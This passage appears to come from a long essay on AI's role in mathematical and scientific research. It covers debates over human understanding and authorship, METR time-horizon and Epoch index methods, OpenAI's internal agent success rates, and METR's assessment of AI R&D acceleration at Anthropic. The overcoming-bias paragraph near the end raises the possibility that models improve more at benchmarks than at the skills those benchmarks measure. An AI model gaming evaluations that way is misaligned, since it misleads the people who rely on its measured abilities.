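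Thurston drew another example from his own career. In the 1970s he quickly proved many theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers, roughly like the pages of a book. Within a couple of years other mathematicians were leaving the field, and some advised students to avoid it because they thought he was solving all its open problems. He insisted that plenty of interesting questions remained. In his later work on three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into explaining his methods and left more for others to prove, and that field grew.

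This is Thurston's own recollection, and he was defending himself. As *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out, the mathematicians Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had just used his later work as an example of speculative mathematics, because he had never fully published the proof. They replied in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* that mathematics also needs reliable proofs in the written record. Their dispute was about insight offered without a complete proof. AI has created the opposite problem, since a company can now publish a computer-checked proof with hardly any insight.

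The mathematician Henry Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that human understanding has practical value, because people who don't understand a subject usually can't tell what they need to know about it. They therefore can't just order answers from an expert who never explains them. When Maryna Viazovska solved a problem that Cohn had worked on for years, her solution opened up new research that he could contribute to. He finds that AI proofs are often messy and poorly motivated, and that going through them can be awful even when they are correct.

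This complaint is fair, but it is about current models. A system that excelled at everything would also excel at explaining, and could rewrite a proof for each reader and answer questions at any hour. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), the mathematician M. Levent Doğan agrees that mathematics is about understanding, but asks why anyone should assume that AI will become extremely good at proofs without improving at the rest. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, who wrote the other response, calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury". Few people who use GPS know how it works, and nobody misses the old methods of finding longitude.

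The medalists could answer that understanding is worth having for its own sake, which would still be true after general AI. But that is a reason for people to learn mathematics, and they can learn what someone else discovered. Cohn replies that nobody learns anything deeply without exploring it, which seems right, though the problem they explore doesn't have to be unsolved. Tim Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He started with a case that Euler had settled more than 200 years earlier, and what he found out helped him years later. A student could learn just as much from a problem that an AI had already solved.

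András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, wants to preserve people's ability to understand and explore mathematics, but sees no reason to keep problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working (Proofs and Prompts, *AI and Mathematics*, 2026).

Gowers also doubts that understanding is the only right goal. He says some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, while others try to understand in order to solve problems. The second group has much more to lose from AI, and the declaration offers them little comfort.

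### Interpreting what machines find

Even if machines make the discoveries, people might still have the job of explaining them to one another. Ted Chiang imagined a similar future in "Catching Crumbs from the Table" (*Nature*, 2000), a very short story written as an editorial in a scientific journal that has received no original research for 25 years. "Metahumans", people with enhanced minds, now make all the discoveries and share them in a form that nobody else can follow. The remaining human scientists interpret metahuman writings and take apart metahuman devices to see how they work.

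Revue21's *Maths et IA* describes a gloomier version, a story the mathematician Richard Schwartz published in September 2026. In 2035, its hero works in a university department that has shrunk to a small group deciphering obscure texts written by AI. He learns that AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. AI actually proved it two months after Schwartz's story came out.

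Arvind Narayanan, who expects AI to spread slowly, is more optimistic about this kind of work. In the July 2026 talk he published in his newsletter AI as Normal Technology, he predicted that new tools and specialized jobs would emerge to help people understand AI's solutions. He thinks understanding is central to why people do science, and that plans to automate science wrongly treat it as something that slows research down.

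Jobs interpreting AI's results for people would last only as long as AI explained them badly, or its owners didn't bother to make it explain them. If AI explained its results as well as anyone could, readers could go straight to it. If people couldn't understand even the best possible explanation, a human interpreter wouldn't help. So interpretation is probably a good career for some years, but that is a poor reason to think human research will always be needed.

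### Checking and directing

AI still makes mistakes, and someone has to catch them. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, the mathematician Najib Idrissi (2026) writes that when a model gives him a promising argument, he asks two or three other models to find flaws in it, and then reads it critically himself. The other models save him time, but he doesn't treat their agreement as proof, because their errors aren't independent.

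In mathematics, though, computers can already do much of the checking. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* recounts how Tom Hales proved a famous conjecture about packing spheres, using hundreds of pages and extensive computer calculations. After years of work the referees couldn't certify the whole proof, so Hales looked for a way to check it by computer. Mathematicians now write such proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can test every step. Christina Pagel's *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (2026) puts the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis at 17 million lines. Reading it at one line a second, 40 hours a week, would take more than two years. People still have to confirm that the formal statement at the top says what they intended, but that takes far less time than checking the proof.

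Most research has no equivalent of Lean, so Narayanan expects people to spend more of their time on evaluation. He compares this to the move from rowing boats to engines. The rowers' work disappeared, but large modern ships still have dozens of specialized jobs that involve deciding where to go and how to get there. He suggested that about half of a major machine learning conference might be on evaluation, though he admitted he had just made up the number. He also called automated peer review a trap. Reviewers decide which ideas a field takes seriously, so he thinks researchers who hand reviewing to AI give up control over the field's direction.

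He expects evaluation to stay human because AI is much better at tasks with checkable answers, and judgment is hard to check. This is a sensible forecast for the next few years, but similar gaps between AI abilities have closed before. If AI's judgment became better than any reviewer's, people who still insisted on reviewing papers themselves would make the reviews worse.

People might still have a good reason to insist on a say in research that machines do better, just as a patient can accept that a surgeon knows best and still want the final say about an operation. *The Mirage of Autonomous AI Scientists* makes the related argument that scientific discoveries, including those in climate research, have value only because people care about them. A machine can't find out what matters to people without taking account of what they want.

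That argument would hold even if machines excelled at everything, because it concerns who has the right to decide. But it implies that everyone affected has that right, and scientists are a small part of that group. Patients could choose which diseases AI should work on without doing any research themselves. The need for human direction therefore protects few research jobs, apart from those of the specialists who would check that AI was under control.

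### Research as a good in itself

Julian Togelius, who studies AI and games at New York University, makes a more personal argument in his 2025 post "Please, Don't Automate Science!" After hearing a conference panel discuss how AI could replace people at every stage of research, he protested from the audience that this would take away something many people in the room loved and that gave their lives meaning. He opposes automation so complete that nobody can usefully contribute any more, but he doesn't object to AI that helps scientists and leaves them with important work.

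Togelius later tried something close to it, with nothing left for a person to do except read the result. *Where we're at* (Togelius, 2026) describes how, in May 2026, he told the coding agent Claude Code to think of an idea for a paper in the style of his own work, write the code, run the experiments and write the paper, without stopping until it had finished.

*david hogg on why we do astrophysics in the face of llms* (2026) quotes a thought experiment about the same motive from the astrophysicist David Hogg. If astronomers only wanted to know how the universe works, he says, they would start a hedge fund and use the profits to pay other people to do astrophysics. The blogger who quotes him doubts that good scientists would be good at business. The blogger may be right, but most astronomers wouldn't want to swap jobs even if they were sure to make the money, so Hogg's point still holds.

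Chess suggests that people can go on enjoying an activity long after machines surpass them at it, since millions still play. But chess players mostly want to beat an opponent, which they can still do, whereas scientists usually want to find out something that nobody knows, which they can't do if an AI has already found it. People could still enjoy working on hard problems, but the chance to add to human knowledge might become rare or disappear. Togelius cares mainly about that chance, so his argument shows how much people would lose if machines did all the research, but it can't show that people would keep that chance.

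The hardest objection comes from medicine. A panelist asked Togelius whether he would put the joy of science ahead of a cure for cancer. He answered that people would find a cure eventually, and that getting it sooner wouldn't be worth never being able to do science again. Cancer kills about ten million people a year. If a cure would save half of them, and keeping people in charge of research delayed it by one year, five million more people would die. It is hard to see how researchers' satisfaction could justify that.

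But people can often do research without delaying anyone. If a human team adds a month to the design of a drug that takes ten years to test, the drug arrives one month later, and there is no delay if AI works on the same problem separately. Togelius's position is much easier to defend for astronomy or pure mathematics, where hardly anyone dies waiting for a result. It is hardest to defend where a human scientist has to approve each step and is slower and worse at it than the machine.

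### Choosing to keep people in research

Narayanan and many mathematicians think people can decide how far machines replace them. Narayanan applies this to his own work by trying to master a new task before letting AI help with it, and by spending about ten hours a week learning new subjects and ways of working. Peter Scholze, another of the medalists, works on his ideas without AI. He argues in IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics* that mathematics can thrive only in a community of human mathematicians.

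Individual choices may not be enough to preserve such a community. A young mathematician who avoids AI will probably publish less than one who uses it, and universities hire largely on publications. Lior Pachter argues in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else* (2026) that mathematicians have not treated students and ideas with the care that the medalists describe. Doğan adds that it would be strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. Both criticisms suggest that mathematicians should start by changing what they reward.

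Credit for discoveries is one of the rewards that research communities control. In June 2026 a group of mathematicians published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorses. The thousands of people who have signed it want AI to support human creativity without replacing it. Geo News' *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026) reports that they fear AI will deprive researchers of credit for the work it builds on. The declaration reserves credit for humans, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026).

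The AI companies credit authorship differently. Quanta reports that OpenAI signs its papers as a company, and Revue21 found no individual authors on the more than 700 papers OpenAI released overnight in October. Anthropic lists its model Claude as an author, but its practice varies. The Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in person, as work done with Claude.

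People also disagree about credit for the human contribution. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University who worked with Alpöge on the equations of fluid flow, accused OpenAI of pressing him not to credit Alpöge, as Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* reports. He also accused the company of copying the approach the two had spent months developing. OpenAI denied having access to their work, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*.

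An author's name on a paper helps that person get a job, identifies who will answer for mistakes, and records where the ideas came from. Claude doesn't need a job and can't answer for mistakes as a person can, which is a good reason to require a human author, or at least a company that takes responsibility. But if the only named author typed a single question, the record of where the ideas came from is wrong. Journals could fix most of this by requiring a separate statement of what the AI did.

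Mathematicians could also give more credit for explaining. Thurston complained in 1994 that his colleagues' emphasis on credit for theorems was holding mathematics back. Cohn says mathematicians still give less credit for improving a proof than for finding it, though he expects this to change, perhaps quickly. If AI makes new theorems easy to produce, departments would have good reason to hire people who can explain them clearly. That reason would hold for as long as people explain better than AI does.

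A society could choose to keep people in research even after that advantage disappears, because the choice depends on what it wants and will pay for. Many governments still support orchestras more than a century after the invention of recorded music. They could support number theorists and astronomers in the same way, although today's ten million researchers far outnumber the musicians they pay for. They would find it much harder to explain to patients why a human team was still looking for a drug that AI could have found a year earlier.

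## Do the capability trends predict real research work?

Societies will face that choice soon only if AI keeps improving as fast as many forecasters expect. Their forecasts rely heavily on two trends based on tests, METR's time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026 OpenAI began publishing how often AI agents succeed at the jobs its own researchers give them, and Google followed. Agents do far worse on those jobs than the tests suggest, and people disagree about whether they are improving at them as quickly.

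### How METR measures a time horizon

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) started with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the easiest, picking out a particular kind of file from four names, takes a person three seconds. One of the longest, making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster, takes eight hours. METR timed skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, on most of the tasks. A task's length is the average time taken by the people who succeeded, or the researchers' estimate if there were no usable timings.

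Each AI agent then attempts each task about eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. Tasks that take people longer are usually harder for AI too, so METR fits a falling curve to the results:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the agent succeeds at a task that takes a person time $t$. METR fits $h$ and $\beta$ to each model's results. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is $h/4^{1/\beta}$. A model with $h$ of two hours and $\beta$ of 1 would succeed at half of two-hour tasks, 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. In the 2025 results, the 80% horizons were one-sixth to one-quarter as long as the 50% horizons.

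A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person about 12 hours, though people often misread it as how long an AI can work alone. Agents usually finish such tasks much faster than a person would. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a measured horizon of a little over two hours, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks near that length, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Someone who knew in advance which tasks it could do would find it much more useful than "50%" suggests.

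### The trend and its error ranges

From 2019 to early 2025, the 50% horizon of the best models doubled about every 207 days, or seven months. It rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, and the 80% horizon grew at almost the same rate. In January 2026, METR switched to a larger set of 228 tasks and found that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Part of this speedup came from lower scores for old models. One 2023 version of GPT-4 dropped from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, which makes the growth since then look steeper.

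| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1¼ to 3⅓ hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3½ hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5⅓ hours | 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The first four rows are METR's January estimates. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered its estimated horizons for recent models by up to 20%. The range for Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), which quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". Opus 4.6 could do some of METR's hardest tasks, so few tasks were left that could show the limit of its abilities. METR had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight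 hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest.

Small choices in the analysis therefore change the estimates a lot. METR found in March 2026 that leaving out the tasks that were public online cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about seven. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects that the model is just good at the kind of optimization problem they contain. METR also recalculated the horizons as if the model had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell to nine hours, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two. This is because a few careless failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, which lowers the estimate at 80% and raises it at 50%.

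When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, a limit the best models had nearly reached.

The recent speed-up is probably real, though there was good reason to doubt it. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's data and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. So raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although each is a tenfold increase. Models crossed the easy stretch between GPT-4 in 2023 and OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, which could have made progress look faster than it was. But the horizon then rose from about 40 minutes for o1 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in 14 months, doubling every 3.4 months. Even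 with the lower figure of seven hours for Opus 4.6, it doubled about every four months.

The trend will eventually slow, but nobody has shown that it has started to. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes how a team at Wharton fitted flattening curves to the data in early 2026, and the next model exceeded their forecast.

### The capability index

Most benchmarks are informative for only a few years, because models soon get nearly full marks, so the Epoch Capabilities Index combines many of them. A statistical model estimates the ability of each AI and the difficulty of each test that best explain all the results. This makes it possible to compare two AIs that never took the same test, as long as results from other AIs connect the tests they did take. Epoch AI's scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

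The method doesn't time people, so a score doesn't translate directly into hours of work. Forecasters use a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. The best score is rising by about 14 points a year by Epoch AI's count and by 16.4 in OpenAI's internal version, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). By that rule, the horizon would double roughly every four months, in line with METR's recent trend. But the rule comes from models METR had already tested, so it may not hold for stronger ones.

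*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, April 2026) tests whether progress has sped up by fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability. The curves range from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a particular date. Epoch AI repeatedly hid the later results and checked which curve best predicted the following six months. Three of the measures had accelerated: the index, METR's time horizon and a combined score on mathematics tests. A pair of straight lines described the acceleration best. The line for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was two to three times as steep as the line for earlier models.

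On METR's logarithmic scale, a straight line means steady doubling. The result therefore fits steady doubling with a single change of pace in 2024 slightly better than the ever-faster doublings that *AI 2027* assumed. Some accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so the result doesn't rule them out.

The fourth measure, a set of machine learning problems called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, unlike in the work companies have been training them for. Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier results for this measure, too few to be sure of detecting a change. But Epoch AI warns that the other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos avanzan al doble de velocidad que antes* (2026) reports that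 METR gave the same warning about its finding that Anthropic's version of the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025.

### Tidy tasks and messy ones

METR's researchers knew that their tasks were cleaner than ordinary work. They listed 16 features that make a task messy, such as a changing environment or a limited resource, and scored their longer tasks on them. The average score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both, which gives some support for extending the trend to research. However, even the messiest tasks METR tested were tidier than writing a research paper, so the results don't show whether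 the trend holds for work that messy.

Other critics question the human completion times that METR uses for comparison. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed a very small and unrepresentative group of people. If that group were consistently twice as slow as typical professionals, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. The objection is more serious if the error grows with task length, which is possible because METR timed so few people on the longest tasks.

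Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, says that success half the time is a low bar, and that software engineers oversee projects lasting months or years. He is right that a 50% success rate would be far too low for much research. Measuring horizons at 80% success addresses only part of his complaint. METR can't measure them at 99%, because it would need many more tasks and they would have to be very short.

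### What agents do inside OpenAI

The best evidence about real research comes from two reports by OpenAI. The later one, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), estimates that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. These are tasks researchers actually give to agents, with any vagueness or poor planning left in.

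Success varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor training runs and 72% of technical questions, but only 35% of requests to launch a training run. They did worst at writing the code that runs finished models for users, at 25%. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories, including 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Task length alone is evidently a poor guide to difficulty here, since watching a training run can occupy a person for hours, most of them spent waiting.

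OpenAI cautions that the mix of tasks may have changed as the models improved. If researchers learned what agents are good at and delegated more of it, the success rate would rise even if the models hadn't improved. If they instead delegated harder tasks, the figures would understate the models' improvement.

The earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), found that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents had completed successfully in the previous six months required a person to step in at least once. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out the cases where the classifier was unsure. The company also announced that it had met its target of building an automated research intern, defined as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a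 skilled researcher a few days. Two months later, its agents were finishing about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own, so this human direction can involve a lot of work.

Researchers still use coding agents heavily. By mid-August the research staff were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of running time as a day. By October the median researcher was using $2,400 worth of agent time a day at list prices, up from $1,500 a month earlier. Staff were also asked what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answers to two separate questions were 40% of their team's people and 30% of its computing power.

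Agents that fail at most half-day jobs can still be worth paying a lot for where their results are easy to check, as they often are in programming. Suppose a job would take a researcher six hours and an agent has a 35% chance of doing it. Delegating the job saves the researcher about two hours on average, less the time spent briefing the agent and checking its work. This is well worth it if briefing and checking take half an hour, but a waste of time if they take three hours.

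Ideas are harder to check, and most of them still came from people. Researchers credited people with every central idea they named in GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some people who worked on the first stage of training said they had developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent. One said their idea worked well only after the agent suggested a change, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026).

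Researchers also thought agents still lacked research taste. Some complained of "AI slop" that needs close review before anyone scales it up, and TechRadar adds that finished-looking work can contain mistakes that take a lot of work to correct. But one researcher had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long. In an internal poll reported by Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. People still have to choose the projects and check the results.

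### The price of further progress

METR has compared agents with people directly on a live research problem, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, the volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR found that people needed about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500, for each additional 1% of speed. METR then gave six models up to $10,000 a run to estimate what it calls the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement and below which the agent would achieve more.

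The estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025, made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 sped up the training by about 1% and 1.5%, respectively. METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain, and newer models might do better. Still, within about a year, agents went from making no real progress to being competitive on small budgets, on a problem where people had already made dozens of improvements.

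### Naam's 16 minutes

The writer Ramez Naam has estimated the gap between benchmarks and real work. From the companies' data, he estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. On METR's chart, Claude Mythos Preview reaches the same success rate on four-hour tasks. For newer models, Naam uses benchmark estimates based on the capability index. These task lengths are 33 times as long as the real-work figure at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google, which implies around nine and six hours.

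The 16 minutes already includes an adjustment in AI's favor. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for failures that weren't the model's fault, such as those caused by ambiguous or impossible requests and broken tools. Such failures have a large effect on an 80% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of four hours on sound requests and a $\beta$ of 1 has an 80% horizon of one hour on those requests. If 10% of all requests are hopeless, it has to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, and its measured 80% horizon drops to 30 minutes. If 15% are hopeless, the horizon is 15 minutes. If 20% are hopeless, it has no 80% horizon at all, however capable it is. Naam says the uncertainty in his adjustment doesn't change his main conclusions, but a figure this sensitive to hopeless requests is a weak basis for precise comparisons.

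Another possible explanation is that the two sources use different people's hours. METR times skilled people who are new to a project. On real jobs from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the AI performed as the contractors' times would predict. If OpenAI's estimates refer to researchers who know the project well, work that takes them 16 minutes would take a contractor between 80 minutes and nearly five hours. That could explain the whole gap with METR's four hours, but not the 33-fold gap with newer models. Naam acknowledges that forecasters expected familiarity with the project to make a difference of up to ten times.

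But this explanation also means that the METR chart predicts less capable AI than it seems to. If contractors take 5 to 18 times as long as someone who knows the project, a month of work on METR's scale would take that person only 9 to 33 hours. An AI that could reliably do that work would be very valuable to a laboratory, but it would be doing jobs that take an experienced team member one to four days.

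In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania uses Naam's chart to answer a critic who had extended the benchmark trends to argue that very capable AI is close. The chart is good evidence against the claim that AI can already do a day's research reliably, but weaker evidence against a forecast, because steady doubling soon makes up for a low starting point, as Naam says. Naam's case against the forecasts depends on his other finding, that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trends predicted.

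### Extrapolating to a month of work

A working month is about 167 hours, so a horizon of $h$ hours must double $\log_2(167/h)$ times to reach it. The table counts from April 2026 for METR's figure and from October 2026 for Naam's, and assumes a constant doubling time.

| 80% horizon at the start | Doublings to reach 167 hours | Date at 4 months a doubling | Date at 7 months a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
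| 4 hours (METR) | 5.4 | Early 2028 | Mid-2029 |
| 16 minutes (OpenAI) | 9.3 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| 9 minutes (Google) | 10.1 | Early 2030 | Late 2032 |

Starting from 16 minutes instead of four hours delays the date by two to three years. That matters for a forecast of general AI in 2028, but not for deciding whether it will arrive in the next decade or the next century. A one-month horizon may also be too low a bar. Kokotajlo's forecast for the Automated Coder requires a horizon of a year, which takes another 3.6 doublings and adds 14 to 25 months.

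The rate of growth matters far more than the starting point, and OpenAI's figures give a confusing picture of it. Fitting METR's curve to the success rates for the two groups of tasks, and treating their typical lengths as 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives these rough estimates:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

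Measured at a 50% success rate, agents have been improving at real research tasks almost as fast as on METR's tests, but at an 80% success rate they have hardly improved, which is consistent with Naam's view. If the 80% horizon, the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time, keeps doubling every 19 months, it won't reach a month of work until about 2041. If it starts doubling as fast as the 50% horizon, it will get there in 2030.

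The 19-month figure is sensitive to small changes in the results, because no task in either group is close to 16 minutes long. If agents had completed 33% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the fitted curve would be steeper, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes and doubling in under eight months, and the date would be 2032. Naam's conclusion is firmer than this calculation because he had OpenAI's month-by-month results for tasks of different lengths, but it still covers only a few months.

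Slow growth at 80% has two plausible explanations. Agents may be learning to do some long tasks without becoming dependable at short ones, as Marcus would expect. Or researchers may trust agents more and so give them vaguer requests. A larger share of requests would then be impossible for any agent to complete, which would hold the 80% horizon down even as the models improve. OpenAI could test these explanations by giving each new model the same few hundred real requests from early 2026 and having researchers grade the results. If the 80% horizon on that fixed set doubled every four or five months, Naam's objection would justify pushing the forecasts back by a few years at most. If it barely moved while benchmark scores kept climbing, the benchmarks would be a poor guide to when AI can do a researcher's job.

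## Is AI speeding up its own development, and will the speed-up grow?

Any date based on a steady doubling time assumes that AI will keep improving at the same pace. If AI helps to build its successors, the doubling time could shorten, and forecasts that look too early now could turn out to be about right. There is fairly good evidence that AI already speeds up its own development. It is much less clear whether the speed-up will keep growing, because that depends on how quickly discoveries get harder and how much researchers can do without more computing power.

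### METR's study of Anthropic

The most thorough outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models and figures on training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They also interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

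METR found that Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), equivalent to about two years of progress at the old pace in one year. Other ways of analyzing the data gave results between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from other companies, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

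Once the graph includes the three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October, it is much harder to argue that progress jumped once, when Claude Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, and otherwise kept the same pace. Mowshowitz says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue this.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but that other causes played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. Eighty percent of an increase of 0.9 is about 0.7, which matches the AI Futures Project's speed-up factor of 1.7.

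Anthropic's staff told METR that AI still speeds up research mainly by assisting them, although there are signs that AI working alone will soon contribute more. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

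METR also looked for anything that might stop further progress in the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data, new methods, or computing power for training and experiments. It found no evidence of a serious bottleneck, but it isn't confident in that finding because its view changed several times as Anthropic gave it more detailed information.

Outsiders can check very little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's roughly 100-page report. McCandlish said that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment, and METR's staff disagreed about how to interpret what they saw.

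METR says its findings could be wrong in either direction. The index is biased toward tasks with checkable answers, and Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is. But some growth rates had risen again shortly before the study ended, and the index has sometimes understated AI's real-world effects.

Anthropic's public statements had been more cautious. In August the company acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but put the factor below two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of its risk report was just below two, and the company considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*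 (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Other explanations for the doubling

The estimate depends heavily on when the faster trend is taken to begin. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives two figures that Anthropic published with Mythos Preview. If the faster trend began with Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a factor of 1.86. If it began one model later, with Opus 4.6, growth rose to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28. The second figure is a poor basis for a forecast because it depends on one very large jump over two months.

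A jump could also account for part of METR's result. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph using only Anthropic's largest kind of model at each date. A jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before fitted the data quite well. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd had suggested in May that Anthropic might have trained Mythos with an unusually large increase in computing power, since the model cost about five times as much to use. Such an increase brings future progress forward, but a company can't repeat it every few months. METR's finding about training compute makes such an increase less likely to explain the whole year.

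*nostalgebraist's Shortform* offers an explanation that is harder to dismiss. OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models and agents were still too weak to have caused the change. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later. On this account, each company has sped up once, and reinforcement learning can explain both speed-ups without AI doing the research.

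This would fit METR's view that other causes mattered in late 2025. It might also help explain why the acceleration looks smaller when other companies' models are included, since OpenAI's earlier speed-up would already be in the older trend. METR's staff saw other evidence that made them think AI is the main reason the faster pace has lasted, but outsiders can't compare that evidence with nostalgebraist's explanation.

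The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano argue that increased spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. METR's finding about training compute addresses only part of their argument, because an AI company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. But their explanation requires these inputs to have grown faster than before. If research spending had doubled every year before October 2025, for example, another doubling would have been needed just to keep up the old pace as discoveries got harder. METR saw figures for staff and computing that would help test whether inputs grew faster, but most of its key evidence is not public.

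The scores may exaggerate progress. Overcoming Bias' *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* mentions that companies may be improving more at benchmarks than at what the benchmarks are meant to measure. OpenAI's data gives some reason to worry about this, since its agents' reliability on researchers' real tasks grew slowly between March and October. For Anthropic's models, METR's result is therefore better evidence of faster improvement in programming and mathematics than of faster improvement in everything a researcher does.

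### How much faster do people work with AI?

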